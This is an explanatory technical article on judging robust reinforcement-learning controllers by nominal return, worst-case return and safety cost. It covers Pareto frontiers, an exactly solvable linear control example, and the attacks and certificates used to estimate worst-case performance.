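# Judging robust controllers by worst-case return, nominal return and safety violation: how Pareto frontiers are built and read

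## The three quantities and what a Pareto frontier is

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, adjusting it to collect more of the numerical reward it receives for its actions. A controller trained this way can do well in the simulator where it learned but fail when a sensor drifts or a motor weakens. It can also collect reward by doing things its designers wanted to rule out. Researchers therefore score such controllers on three quantities. Nominal return measures how well the controller does in ordinary conditions, worst-case return measures how well it does under the most harmful disturbance from a stated set, and safety cost measures how much it breaks a safety rule. One controller rarely comes first on all three, so papers on robust control compare controllers and training methods using a Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes that cannot be improved on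 one quantity without getting worse on another.

### A car on a circle

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained a simulated car to drive clockwise around a circle. The car is rewarded for circling, but a safety rule requires it to stay within a zone smaller than the circle, so the path with the highest reward goes outside the zone.

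At each time step the car receives an observation, a list of numbers describing its state. The policy, π for short, turns that observation into an action, here a command to the motors. Strictly, as Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state; in most current work a neural network computes it. The simulator then works out the next state and pays the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is the return. Returns vary by chance from one episode to the next, so the useful figure is an average:

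J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r_T the reward at the last, and E the average over episodes. When nothing disturbs the car, J(π) is the nominal return. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up rewards this way. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, instead multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The two conventions can rank the same policies differently, and returns computed under different conventions do not belong on the same plot.

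### Worst-case return

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark of disturbed control tasks, sorts its tests by whether the disturbance affects the observation, the action or the environment. A perturbed observation changes the numbers that reach the policy but not the car's actual state. A perturbed action alters the command after the policy has issued it. A heavier chassis or a slicker floor changes the environment's dynamics, the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. Perturbing actions is similar to changing the dynamics, because noise added to a command also changes which state is likely to follow.

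The perturbation set contains every disturbance that the evaluation allows, and the budget, usually written ε, fixes its size. In their experiments Liu and colleagues let each number in the observation shift by at most ε, up or down, at every step; for the car, ε is 0.05. Write ν for one disturbance, B for the perturbation set, and J(π, ν) for the return of policy π when ν acts on it. The worst-case return is then

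J_wc(π) = min J(π, ν), over all ν in B

Grand-Clément uses the same construction for changed dynamics, with the minimum (strictly, an infimum) taken over a set of transition probabilities. Even deciding whether the worst-case return of one fixed policy falls below a given number can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Researchers mostly use attacks instead, which are procedures that search the set for harmful disturbances. The worst-case return cannot exceed the nominal return when the perturbation set includes the option of changing nothing, as it normally does.

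A worst-case return is meaningless without the set of disturbances it covers. The software library *RobustRLlib* (2026) defines each perturbation by its source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule and random seed, with an optional schedule. Many of its modes draw the disturbance at random or apply a fixed one, such as a constant sensor offset or a delayed command. Its adversarial mode instead searches a bounded set for a disturbance tailored to the policy under test. Return under random noise is worth knowing, but it may be much higher than worst-case return.

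Budgets for different kinds of disturbance are not comparable either. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test on a simulated running robot that compares observation noise and action noise of the same standard deviation. Observation noise did more damage at both noise levels, but the damage from action noise grew faster between them. The paper warns that noise with equal standard deviations need not be equally disruptive. A policy that withstands ε = 0.1 on its actions may therefore still fail at ε = 0.1 on its observations.

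Nominal return is worth keeping as an axis even if the worst case is what matters, because selecting on worst-case return alone can discard return that was available without lowering the worst case. Grand-Clément gives an example with two policies and two possible sets of dynamics. The first policy earns 1 under both sets, while the second earns 1 under one set and 2 under the other. Both policies have a worst-case return of 1, the best that any policy can reach in that problem, yet nobody would choose the first.

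### Safety cost, and a fourth number

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance in varied conditions, respect for explicit constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and openness to human intervention. Worst-case return is close to the first, and safety cost measures the second. A controller with a perfect safety cost may still fail on the last two.

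The cost is a signal of its own, separate from the reward. In Safety Gym, the benchmark suite that Ray and colleagues built, the default cost is 1 at any step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Writing c for the cost at each step,

C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T]

and the task sets a cost limit, d. A policy with C(π) ≤ d is feasible. Because C is an average, a feasible policy can still have terrible episodes. With a limit of 10, a car that stays in its zone in 95 episodes out of 100 and spends 200 steps outside in each of the other five just passes. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe stricter forms, which cap the probability of a large total or cap the cost at every single step.

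Disturbances affect cost as well as return, so there is a worst-case safety cost too:

C_wc(π) = max C(π, ν), over all ν in B

A plot with "three axes" thus draws on four numbers, and a reader has to find out which of the two costs it shows, because they can differ greatly. In a related task, Liu and colleagues reward a car for driving fast between two boundaries and assign a cost when it crosses them or speeds. A policy from a standard safe-training method earned a return of about 561 with a cost of 0.16 when nothing disturbed it. Under an attack that searched for observations leading to higher reward, its return rose to about 625 and its cost to 184. This failure could not be seen in the nominal cost, and checking for a drop in return would also have missed it.

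The disturbance that lowers return most may not be the one that raises cost most. On the circle task, an attack known for lowering return raised cost less than random noise did, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a car doing badly at its task may stay away from the dangerous region. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines the two worst cases separately, evaluating return under the dynamics worst for return and each constraint under the dynamics worst for that constraint. The resulting pair of numbers is conservative, perhaps overly so, because there may be no single disturbance that produces both. Relying on the cost recorded during an attack on return is more dangerous, because that cost is neither the nominal nor the worst-case one and can make a fragile policy look safe.

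### Safety as a limit and safety as an objective

The usual way to combine return and cost is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action; the constrained version adds costs and limits. The problem is then to

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

and the robust version puts disturbed return and disturbed cost in place of the nominal ones. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more than the best feasible policy. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, or it would itself be the best feasible one. They also prove that, where tempting policies exist and the policy class is slightly enlarged, the best feasible policy has a cost of exactly d. The intuition is that any unused allowance could pay for following a tempting policy some of the time. The nominal optimum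 therefore has no slack, and any disturbance that raises its cost at all makes it infeasible.

The alternative is to treat low cost as another objective and trade it off against return. Ray and colleagues object that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A constraint can represent that point with its limit d, which a plain list of objectives lacks. Ray and colleagues also rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that when safety is an objective, whether the trained policy is safe depends on the objectives' weights, so safety is not guaranteed in general.

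The saturation argument seems right for worst-case cost but weaker for nominal cost. If a car has a cost limit of 10 and a nominal cost of 2, the gap of 8 has value if anything ever disturbs the car. If nobody has measured the worst case, that gap may be the only protection.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) plots the best achievable return against cost. Solving the constrained problem with cost limit d means finding the point on that curve at cost d. The slope at that point is the extra return gained per unit of additional permitted cost. Tightening the limit slightly therefore sacrifices a lot of return where the curve is steep and little where it is flat.

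### Dominance and the frontier

Four invented policies for the car, on a task with a worst-case cost limit of 10, are enough to define the remaining terms.

| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Worst-case safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 320 | 40 |
| B | 400 | 300 | 8 |
| C | 400 | 280 | 5 |
| D | 330 | 310 | 2 |

One policy weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis. It dominates the other if it is also better on at least one axis, and strictly dominates it if it is better on all of them. In the table, A has the highest returns, and each policy further down has a lower cost than the one above it. If cost is treated as an ordinary third objective, no policy dominates any other, so the plot would mark all four as non-dominated and would not help anyone choose among them.

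Under the limit, A is infeasible and is excluded. The other three all satisfy the limit, so their costs no longer affect the comparison. B now dominates C because their nominal returns are equal and B's worst-case return is 20 higher. B and D remain because each is better than the other on one kind of return.

The order of these steps matters. If all four were compared on return alone, A would beat the other three, and removing A afterwards for being unsafe would leave the frontier empty. Li and colleagues note that a policy can be Pareto optimal among the safe policies even though an unsafe one dominates it, so they define dominance among safe policies only.

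B dominates C, but not strictly, because they tie on at least one axis. C is therefore still "weakly Pareto optimal", meaning that no other policy beats it on every axis at once. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, uses this lenient test, counting an algorithm as Pareto-efficient if no other has both higher reward and lower violation. An algorithm with zero violations always passes, because no other can have fewer. In the speed task of Liu and colleagues, six of the seven training methods have a reported nominal cost of 0.0, and the seventh has the highest return. On nominal return and cost, all seven pass the lenient test, but only two remain under ordinary dominance.

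The true Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes of attainable policies that no other attainable policy dominates. Which outcomes are attainable depends on the kind of policy allowed, so each class of policies has its own frontier. In another example from Grand-Clément, with two possible sets of dynamics, a policy that reacts only to the current state and earns 0.67 under one set earns 2.67 under the other. A policy that also uses its history can earn 0.67 under the first set and 3.33 under the second.

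Nobody can list all the attainable policies for a neural network driving a car, so papers plot the empirical frontier, which is the set of non-dominated points among the policies that somebody trained and tested. Spoor and colleagues trace theirs for each task with 25 settings of the weight that training puts on cost. An empirical frontier is provisional, because a policy found later may dominate points on it. If someone found a fifth policy for the invented car with returns of 410 and 315 and a cost of 9, it would remove both B and D from the frontier, showing that they had never been Pareto optimal among all attainable policies.

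One use of such a plot is to choose which policy to deploy. The frontier narrows the choice to B and D, but choosing between them requires information that isn't in the plot. Suppose the worst disturbance occurs in a fraction p of episodes and the rest have no disturbance. B then has a higher average return than D if 70(1 − p) > 10p, which is true when p is less than 7/8. An operator who must guarantee a return of 305 would still choose D.

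The other question is which training method is better, given that each method can produce many policies. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a frontier to compare methods. It pairs two safe-training algorithms first with the scheme it proposes for choosing starting conditions and then with a standard randomized one, runs each pairing at a range of settings, and reports that its scheme greatly expands the frontier. The range of settings is essential because comparing single policies isn't enough to compare methods. If C came from one method and B from another, B's win would show which of those two policies to prefer, but not whether C's method could have produced something better than B at another setting.

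## A control problem whose frontier can be computed exactly

For a neural network the true frontier is out of reach, but in a small enough problem a single formula gives the score of every policy in a class, and the true frontier of that class follows from it. Take a system with one state variable, x, which the controller should hold near zero. It might be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step the controller adds an input u, and a disturbance w pushes the state as well:

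x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The cost of each step is x² + u², which penalizes both distance from the target and the effort of correcting it. Each policy applies a fixed gain k, so u = −kx. With k = 0.5 the controller removes half of the current error at each step, and with k = 1 all of it. Control problems are usually stated in terms of cost rather than reward, so lower is better on both axes here.

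### The nominal cost

Putting u = −kx into the first equation gives x(t+1) = (1−k)x(t) + w(t). In nominal conditions w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 1, drawn afresh at each step. Let V be the long-run variance of x. Each step multiplies the existing variance by (1−k)² and adds 1, so V = (1−k)²V + 1, which gives V = 1/(1−(1−k)²). This requires k to lie between 0 and 2, because outside that range the errors never die out. Since u² = k²x², the average cost per step is

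N(k) = (1+k²) / (1−(1−k)²)

The slope of N has the same sign as k² + k − 1, so N falls to its minimum of 1.618 at k = (√5−1)/2, about 0.618, and then rises.

### The worst-case cost

Now let w be any disturbance, including one designed to do harm. The power of w is the average of its square, and a gain's worst-case score is the largest possible ratio of average cost to disturbance power.

A constant push of size d is the easiest case. The state settles where the correction cancels the push, at x = d/k with u = −d, and the cost per step is d²(1+1/k²). A push that alternates in sign settles into an oscillation of size d/(2−k) instead. In general, a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω (in radians per step) has the ratio

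G(ω) = (1+k²) / (1 + (1−k)² − 2(1−k)cos ω)

For k up to 1 this is largest at ω = 0, the constant push. Any other disturbance is a mixture of frequencies, and its ratio is an average of G weighted by the power at each frequency, so no mixture can do more harm than the worst single frequency. Hence

W(k) = 1 + 1/k², for k up to 1

Above k = 1 the controller overshoots, the alternating push becomes the worst one, and W(k) = (1+k²)/(2−k)².

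Random noise has equal power at all frequencies, so N(k) is the plain average of G, while W(k) is its maximum. Control theorists call the square root of that average the H2 norm and the square root of the maximum the H∞ ("H-infinity") norm. *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (Malik, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) defines both this way for systems of any size. For learned controllers, *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) uses one parameter to move training from average-case to worst-case design. For linear systems without constraints, the objectives at the parameter's two extremes approximate the squared H2 and H∞ norms.

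### The frontier

| Gain k | Nominal cost N | Worst-case ratio W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.813 | 7.250 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| 0.7 | 1.637 | 3.041 |
| 0.8 | 1.708 | 2.563 |
| 0.9 | 1.828 | 2.235 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1.2 | 2.542 | 3.813 |

The gain of 0.4 is too timid. The gains 0.618, 0.7 and 0.8 all beat it on both axes. The gain of 1.2 overcorrects, and every gain from 0.618 to 1 beats it on both axes. The same holds for everything outside that range: below 0.618 both costs fall as k rises, and above 1 both costs rise. Between 0.618 and 1 the nominal cost rises while the worst-case ratio falls, so no gain in the range dominates another. The frontier is exactly this range, and eliminating k gives its equation:

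N = W / (2√(W−1) − 1), for W from 2 to 3.618

The trade-off between nominal cost and worst-case ratio changes greatly along the curve. Increasing k from 0.618 to 0.7 raises the nominal cost by 1.2% and lowers the worst-case ratio by 16%, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1 raises the nominal cost by 9.4% and lowers the ratio by only 10.5%. The first step adds little nominal cost because it starts at the minimum, where the cost is flat. However, no point on the curve stands out as the "balanced" gain.

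The controller at the robust end of the curve, k = 1, does better against slow disturbances than the one at k = 0.618, but worse against fast ones. At k = 0.618 the ratio is 3.62 against a constant push and 0.72 against an alternating one. At k = 1 it is 2 against every disturbance, so the nominal and worst-case figures coincide there.

These results cover only fixed gains. A controller with memory could detect a persistent disturbance and counteract it. Malik and colleagues look for the best such controller, the one with the lowest H2 norm among those whose H∞ norm stays below a chosen limit. Their controller uses the current disturbance as well as past ones, which is slightly more information than the gain −kx uses. They confirm an earlier proof by Alexandre Megretski that, whenever the limit affects the solution, no controller with a finite number of internal variables is optimal, although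 finite approximations come very close. Between its two ends, the tabulated curve is therefore probably a little worse than what controllers with memory could achieve.

The frontier has a similar shape for larger systems, but the increase in the H2 norm needed for full robustness varies a lot. For a model of a chemical reactor, Malik and colleagues report an H2 norm of 6.06 and an H∞ norm of 14.01 for the controller that is best on average. Limiting the H∞ norm to 12 raises the H2 norm only to 6.17. The fully robust controller has a value of 9.94 for both norms, as expected from the flat response at k = 1, so full robustness raises the H2 norm by 64%. For an aircraft model, the increase is under 9%.

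### Two ways to count a violation

A safety rule for this problem could limit the state, for example by requiring |x| ≤ 3, or the control input, for example by requiring |u| ≤ 2. Under nominal noise, x is Gaussian with variance V and u is Gaussian with variance k²V = k/(2−k), so the long-run share of steps that break each rule can be computed from the normal distribution.

| Gain k | Steps with \|x\| > 3 | Steps with \|u\| > 2 |
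|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.64% | 0.006% |
| 0.618 | 0.56% | 0.28% |
| 0.7 | 0.42% | 0.64% |
| 0.8 | 0.33% | 1.43% |
| 0.9 | 0.28% | 2.70% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 4.55% |
| 1.2 | 0.33% | 10.2% |

As k goes from 0.618 to 1, the controller becomes more robust. Violations of the rule on the state halve, while violations of the rule on the input rise about sixteenfold. The system, controllers and noise are identical in both columns, so a claim that robust controllers are safer, or less safe, can depend entirely on what the benchmark's designers chose to count as a violation.

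The choice of rule also changes the frontier. If violations of the state rule become a third axis, the frontier stays the same, because gains below 0.618 or above 1 are worse on all three axes. If violations of the input rule become the third axis, every gain below 0.618 joins the frontier, including 0.4, which had looked plainly bad, because any larger gain applies larger inputs. If violations are capped instead of treated as an axis, a 1% cap on input violations excludes all gains above about 0.75 and raises the best attainable worst-case ratio from 2 to 2.77. A 0.4% cap on state violations requires a gain of at least 0.72.

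The nominal violation rates, 0.56% for k = 0.618 and 0.27% for k = 1, understate how much the gains differ under attack. A constant push of size 2 holds the state at 3.24 when k = 0.618, which breaks the state rule at every step, but at 2 when k = 1, which never breaks it.

### What robustness costs in larger linear systems

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, ask how large the nominal price of robustness is when the state has many components. Their system is

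x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) + δ(t)

where A and B are matrices, w is random noise and δ is an adversary's disturbance. The adversary sees the states, inputs and noise so far but not the future, and its average power may not exceed a budget ε. The cost is again quadratic in x and u. Without the adversary this is the nominal problem, and without the noise it is the H∞ problem. With both present, the authors call it the adversarially robust problem, and the controller minimizes the expected cost under the most harmful δ.

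To solve it, they first replace the budget with a penalty. The adversary may use any amount of power, but each unit subtracts γ² from its objective. When γ is very large, the adversary does almost nothing and the best controller is the nominal one. As γ falls towards a lower limit, γ∞, the controller approaches the H∞ one. For each γ, the best policy is a fixed gain found by solving a matrix equation, and they search for the γ that matches a given budget ε. Because the budget's effect depends on its size relative to the noise, the robust controller depends on the noise level, unlike the nominal one.

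Applied to the one-variable example, their equation reduces to

γ² = k(k+1) / (k²+k−1)

An infinite γ gives k = 0.618, γ² = 6.26 gives 0.7, γ² = 3.27 gives 0.8, γ² = 2.41 gives 0.9, and k reaches 1 as γ² falls to 2. Sweeping γ once traces the whole frontier of fixed gains. But the γ setting differs from the robustness that results. For example, at γ² = 6.26 the actual worst-case ratio is 3.04.

*Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) shows a related gap in a classical design that minimizes an upper bound on the squared H2 norm, subject to a limit on the H∞ norm. In one example the limit was 14, and the ordinary nominal controller already met it, with an H∞ norm of about 9.26. The design still returned a more cautious controller, with an H∞ norm of 8.50 and a slightly higher H2 norm. Plots should therefore show measured robustness rather than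 the setting meant to produce it.

The main results of Lee and colleagues are two bounds on the price, meaning the nominal cost of the robust controller minus that of the nominal one. Write σ² for the noise variance. For large enough γ, and leaving out other constants of the system, the price is

- at most proportional to σ²/(γ⁴ν), and
- at least proportional to σ²η²/γ⁴.

The quantity ν measures controllability, which is how strongly the inputs can move the state, in the direction where they move it least. The quantity η measures how strongly disturbances can move the state under the nominal controller, in the direction where they move it most. The loss in nominal performance is therefore small if the inputs can move the state effectively in every direction, and large if disturbances can move it strongly under the nominal controller.

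The fourth power arises because lowering γ from infinity shifts the gain by an amount proportional to 1/γ², and the nominal cost grows with the square of that shift near its minimum. In the one-variable example, the increase in nominal cost is close to 0.61/γ⁴ when γ is large. The lower bound is about 0.26/γ⁴, which is within a factor of 2.5 of the actual increase. The upper bound contains an unspecified constant, so it cannot be evaluated numerically.

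The upper bound may also be very loose. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derive similar bounds for estimating a state from noisy measurements. In a one-variable test, the lower bound closely followed the true loss in nominal performance, while the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. Their bounds for control apply to the version with a penalty γ, and they only conjecture that the version with a fixed budget depends on the system in the same way. The bounds are good evidence of which systems lose a lot of nominal performance, but not of how much they lose.

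Controllability affects the frontier even with one variable. Let the input act with strength b, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + bu(t) + w(t). A weaker actuator (smaller b) makes both ends of the frontier worse and moves them further apart. Going from the best nominal gain to the most robust one raises the nominal cost by under 4% when b = 2, by 24% when b = 1 (from 1.618 to 2), and by 95% when b = 0.5 (from 2.56 to 5).

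The curves that Lee and colleagues computed in 2022 show the same pattern. Their test system has a position and a velocity. The input changes the velocity, and a parameter ρ sets how much the velocity changes the position, so a small ρ means poor controllability. For each ρ, they designed controllers for adversary budgets from 0 to 0.1, then plotted each controller's nominal cost against its cost under both noise and an adversary of budget 0.1. The second axis therefore mixes average and worst case, unlike W above. As ρ fell, the curves moved up and became wider. The gap between the nominal and the robust controller shrank steadily as ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.2. The costs stopped improving beyond some point, however, because a larger ρ also amplifies disturbances.

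In the 2023 paper, the controller receives only a noisy measurement of the position, and poor controllability and poor measurement compound to make the trade-off more severe. The same happens in a linear model of a cart balancing a pole, where a camera tracks one point on the pole. The lower that point is, the less information the camera provides and the more nominal performance must be given up for robustness.

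### What neural policies take away

The one-variable example is exact because its worst disturbance has a formula. For a neural policy, the evaluator has to search for the worst disturbance, and an incomplete search can reverse a ranking. If an evaluator tested the gains only against an alternating push, the nominal optimum, k = 0.618, would have a cost of 0.72 and the robust gain, k = 1, would have a cost of 2. The fragile controller would then look almost three times as robust as the robust one. The disturbance budget doesn't affect the ranking in this example, because the system is linear and doubling every disturbance quadruples the cost of every gain, but the ranking of two neural policies can change as the budget grows.

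Pai and colleagues also prove that in their mixed problem every gain at which the cost has zero slope is a global optimum, even though the set of permitted gains can have an awkward shape. A descent method that converges to a point within that set has therefore found the best controller. Training a neural network has no such guarantee, so a policy may be far from the frontier just because training went badly. The same can happen in linear problems if the method lacks that guarantee. In another version of their example, with the H∞ limit at 14, Pai and colleagues found that HIFOO, a software package for designing H2 and H∞ controllers, returned a controller with an H2 norm above 10,000, when 4.72 was attainable.

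Optimality also depends on the model. The nominal controller was designed for linear dynamics. When Lee and colleagues simulated the full nonlinear cart and pole, with small random noise and no adversary, it had a significantly higher cost than the robust controller. Learned policies therefore may not show the trade-off in the table.

Finally, a gain of 0.7 always has a nominal cost of 1.637, because the controller doesn't depend on a random seed and the formula averages over the noise exactly. Retraining a neural policy with a new seed gives a different policy, and its cost has to be estimated from a limited number of episodes. Even in the simple example, one simulated run of 1,000 steps at k = 0.618 would estimate the nominal cost with a standard error of about 0.08, which is four times the difference in nominal cost between that gain and 0.7.

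## Measuring worst-case return and worst-case safety cost

Finding a neural policy's worst disturbance means searching an enormous space. An adversary who perturbs observations picks a new perturbation at every step, and each one can change the action and therefore the states that follow. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, points out that choosing the whole sequence well is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary gains whatever the policy loses. Nobody can be sure of solving that problem exactly, so a published "worst-case return" is normally the return under the worst disturbance found.

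### What an attack proves

Write ν̂ for the disturbance that an attack finds. Since ν̂ belongs to the perturbation set,

J_wc(π) ≤ J(π, ν̂) and C_wc(π) ≥ C(π, ν̂)

The attack gives an upper bound on worst-case return and a lower bound on worst-case cost. Unless it finds the true worst case for both, the plotted point makes the policy look better than it is.

An attack can therefore prove a policy unsafe but not safe. In the invented table of four cars, policy A had a worst-case cost of 40 against a limit of 10. If an attack produced that figure, A is infeasible regardless of later attacks. Policy B's cost of 8 would mean only that no attack so far had made B exceed the limit.

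The attacks that need the least computation are greedy and look for the most harmful perturbation at each time step separately. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Wang's ideal greedy attack chooses the observation s + δ that minimizes the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions. An attacker who doesn't know Q can instead push the action probabilities as far as possible from their usual values, which Wang proves is equivalent when the policy is optimal. Both attacks take small steps along a gradient and clip the result back into the perturbation set. On Atari games, these attacks almost disabled policies from standard training, although both these and adversarially trained policies withstood random perturbations.

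A greedy attack can miss harm that takes several steps to build up, because Q estimates what happens if the disturbance stops after the current step. Learned attacks address this with a second network trained, often by reinforcement learning, to do damage over a whole episode. They are slower, and how well they work depends on their training settings.

### How the strength of an attack changes rankings

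Estimates of worst-case performance can be too optimistic by different amounts for different policies, which can change how the policies rank. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) give good evidence that this often happens in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They trained policies with six robust methods and ran 432 configurations of one learned attack against each. The strongest 5% of configurations against one method overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A researcher who tunes an attack on one method and reuses it on the others will therefore tend to overestimate how robust the others are.

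They then tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers of three types, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. These are the lowest returns that each type of attack produced on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker:

| Training method | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |
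| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 | 401 |

Robust SARSA learns a value function and uses it to choose perturbations. SA-RL trains an adversary that outputs the false observation directly, while PA-AD trains one that picks a harmful action and then looks for an observation that induces it. Among the training methods, PA-ATLA trains the policy against a PA-AD-style adversary, and SA-Reg penalizes changes in the policy's output when its input changes. Advis is the paper's new method.

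PA-ATLA looks more than twice as robust as Advis if SA-RL is the only attack used, but Advis looks almost twice as robust if the only attack is Robust SARSA. PA-ATLA holds up well against the kind of adversary it trained with and does worst against the attack that works most differently from that adversary. The defensible comparison uses the lowest return in each row. This puts Advis ahead, though a fourth type of attack could change that.

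The average over attackers is a poor substitute for the minimum. In one comparison of five policies, the mean and the median both ranked first a policy whose return some attackers cut to almost nothing, ahead of a policy with no such failures. Andam and colleagues recommend either the minimum or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of attackers. On Walker2d, Advis has a higher CVaR than SA-Reg for α up to 0.02 and a lower one above that. CVaR reflects how common strong attacks are, but it depends on which attackers the evaluator included. Adding a hundred weak attackers raises the CVaR at a fixed α and leaves the minimum unchanged. The minimum is the right statistic for an axis labelled "worst-case return", but the evaluator should rerun the attack that produced it on fresh episodes, because the lowest of many noisy averages is partly due to chance.

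Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Evaluating the six methods took about 8,300 CPU-hours per environment. Random searches over 7 to 56 configurations of one attack got closer to the full grid's strongest result as the number of configurations increased, but none beat it. Plotting the lowest return found so far against the number of attackers tried helps show whether more search is needed. If the curve is still falling when the computing time runs out, the estimate is unfinished, and giving one method more search than another biases the comparison.

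### Bounds from the other side

A certificate is a proof that no disturbance in a stated set can push the return below some number. Attacks invented later cannot overturn it. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that more advanced attacks broke 13 recently published defences in image classification.

Most certificates for total return rely on smoothing, which means adding Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy reads it. If an adversary shifts the observation slightly, the noisy values after the shift are mostly values that could have occurred without it, so the policy's behaviour cannot change much on average. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, make this exact. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise,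 and suppose that the adversary shifts the first observation by a total of at most ε. The probability of any event then changes by at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If all returns lie between 0 and R, the expected return can fall by at most R times this quantity.

For example, if a smoothed policy with σ = 0.05 has an average return of 480 out of a possible 500, the formula gives 0.08 for ε = 0.01, so the policy is guaranteed to average at least 440. The guarantee drops to 289 for ε = 0.05 and to a nearly worthless 3 for ε = 0.2. By the same argument, expected cost can rise by at most its range times the value the formula gives.

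The full method of Li, Panda and Xiang uses the whole distribution of returns and can do better than this simple calculation. It estimates the distribution from simulated episodes and subtracts a margin for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with 99% confidence. It also covers a risk-averse objective that penalizes variable returns. They build on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which bounds the mean return. *CROP* (2021) bounds either the mean or a chosen percentile.

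The gap between such a bound and an attack result measures the uncertainty only if both refer to the same policy and the same perturbation set, and often they don't. The certificate applies to the smoothed policy, so the attack result and the nominal return must come from that policy too. Li, Panda and Xiang also assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, whereas the attacks in the table act throughout the episode.

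The budgets also differ, because Li, Panda and Xiang limit the combined size of all perturbations in an episode, while most attacks may use their full budget at every step. If an attack shifts each of 20 numbers by 0.05 at each of 300 steps, its perturbation over the episode, treated as one vector, has length 0.05 × √6,000, or about 3.9. A certificate for a whole-episode budget of 0.05 covers only perturbations up to about 1/77 of that length. *CROP* allows a separate budget ε at each of H steps, so its bound on the mean depends on ε√H and weakens as episodes get longer.

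For cost, Liu and colleagues prove a ceiling that needs no smoothing noise. Assume that a policy meets the cost limit d when undisturbed and that its action probabilities change by at most L per unit of change in the observation. Then

C_wc ≤ d + 2LεC_m · (1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²) · (p + γ/(1−γ))

Here C_m is the largest cost of a single step, γ is the discount factor, and p is the highest probability, from any state, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The ceiling is lower when the policy responds smoothly to its input and when states are far from danger, but it is rarely low enough to be useful. With γ = 0.99, L = 1, C_m = 1, ε = 0.05 and even p = 0, the ceiling is more than 20,000 above the limit, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. With the same γ, C_m and p, the ceiling drops below 100 only when Lε is less than about 0.0025.

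Oikarinen and colleagues estimate worst-case return with a method that falls between an attack and a certificate. Given a range of possible inputs, they compute a range for the output of every layer of the network, which they use to list the actions an adversary might be able to induce. Their Greedy Worst-Case Reward is the return from an episode in which the agent always takes the listed action that the policy rates lowest. This estimate is quick to compute for tasks with a few discrete actions, but it isn't a bound. It can be too low because the list may include actions that no perturbation can induce, or too high because always taking the lowest-rated action may miss a more damaging sequence. Oikarinen and colleagues also decline to call training with such ranges a "certified defense", because it gives no certificate for data the network hasn't seen.

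When a certificate and an attack match, the plot should show both, as a bar running from the certified return up to the attacked return. The true worst case lies somewhere on the bar. For cost, the bar runs from the attacked cost up to the certified ceiling. Suppose attacks put the worst-case returns of policies B and D at 300 and 310, and certificates guarantee 180 and 240. D has the higher return at both ends, but the bars overlap, so the order is unproven. A certificate above 300 for D, or an attack that pushes B below 240, would prove that D is better. Without a certificate, the only known lower bound is the lowest return the task allows, and a single dot at the attacked return shows only the optimistic end of the bar.

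### Each axis needs its own attack

Liu and colleagues compare attacks with different aims. All of them show the policy a false observation s̃ within the budget while the true state remains s:

- The maximum action difference attack picks the s̃ that changes the policy's action probabilities most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π(·|s̃) and π(·|s).
- The maximum cost attack picks the s̃ whose resulting action has the highest expected future cost, Q_c(s, a).
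- The maximum reward attack picks the s̃ whose resulting action has the highest expected future reward, Q_r(s, a).

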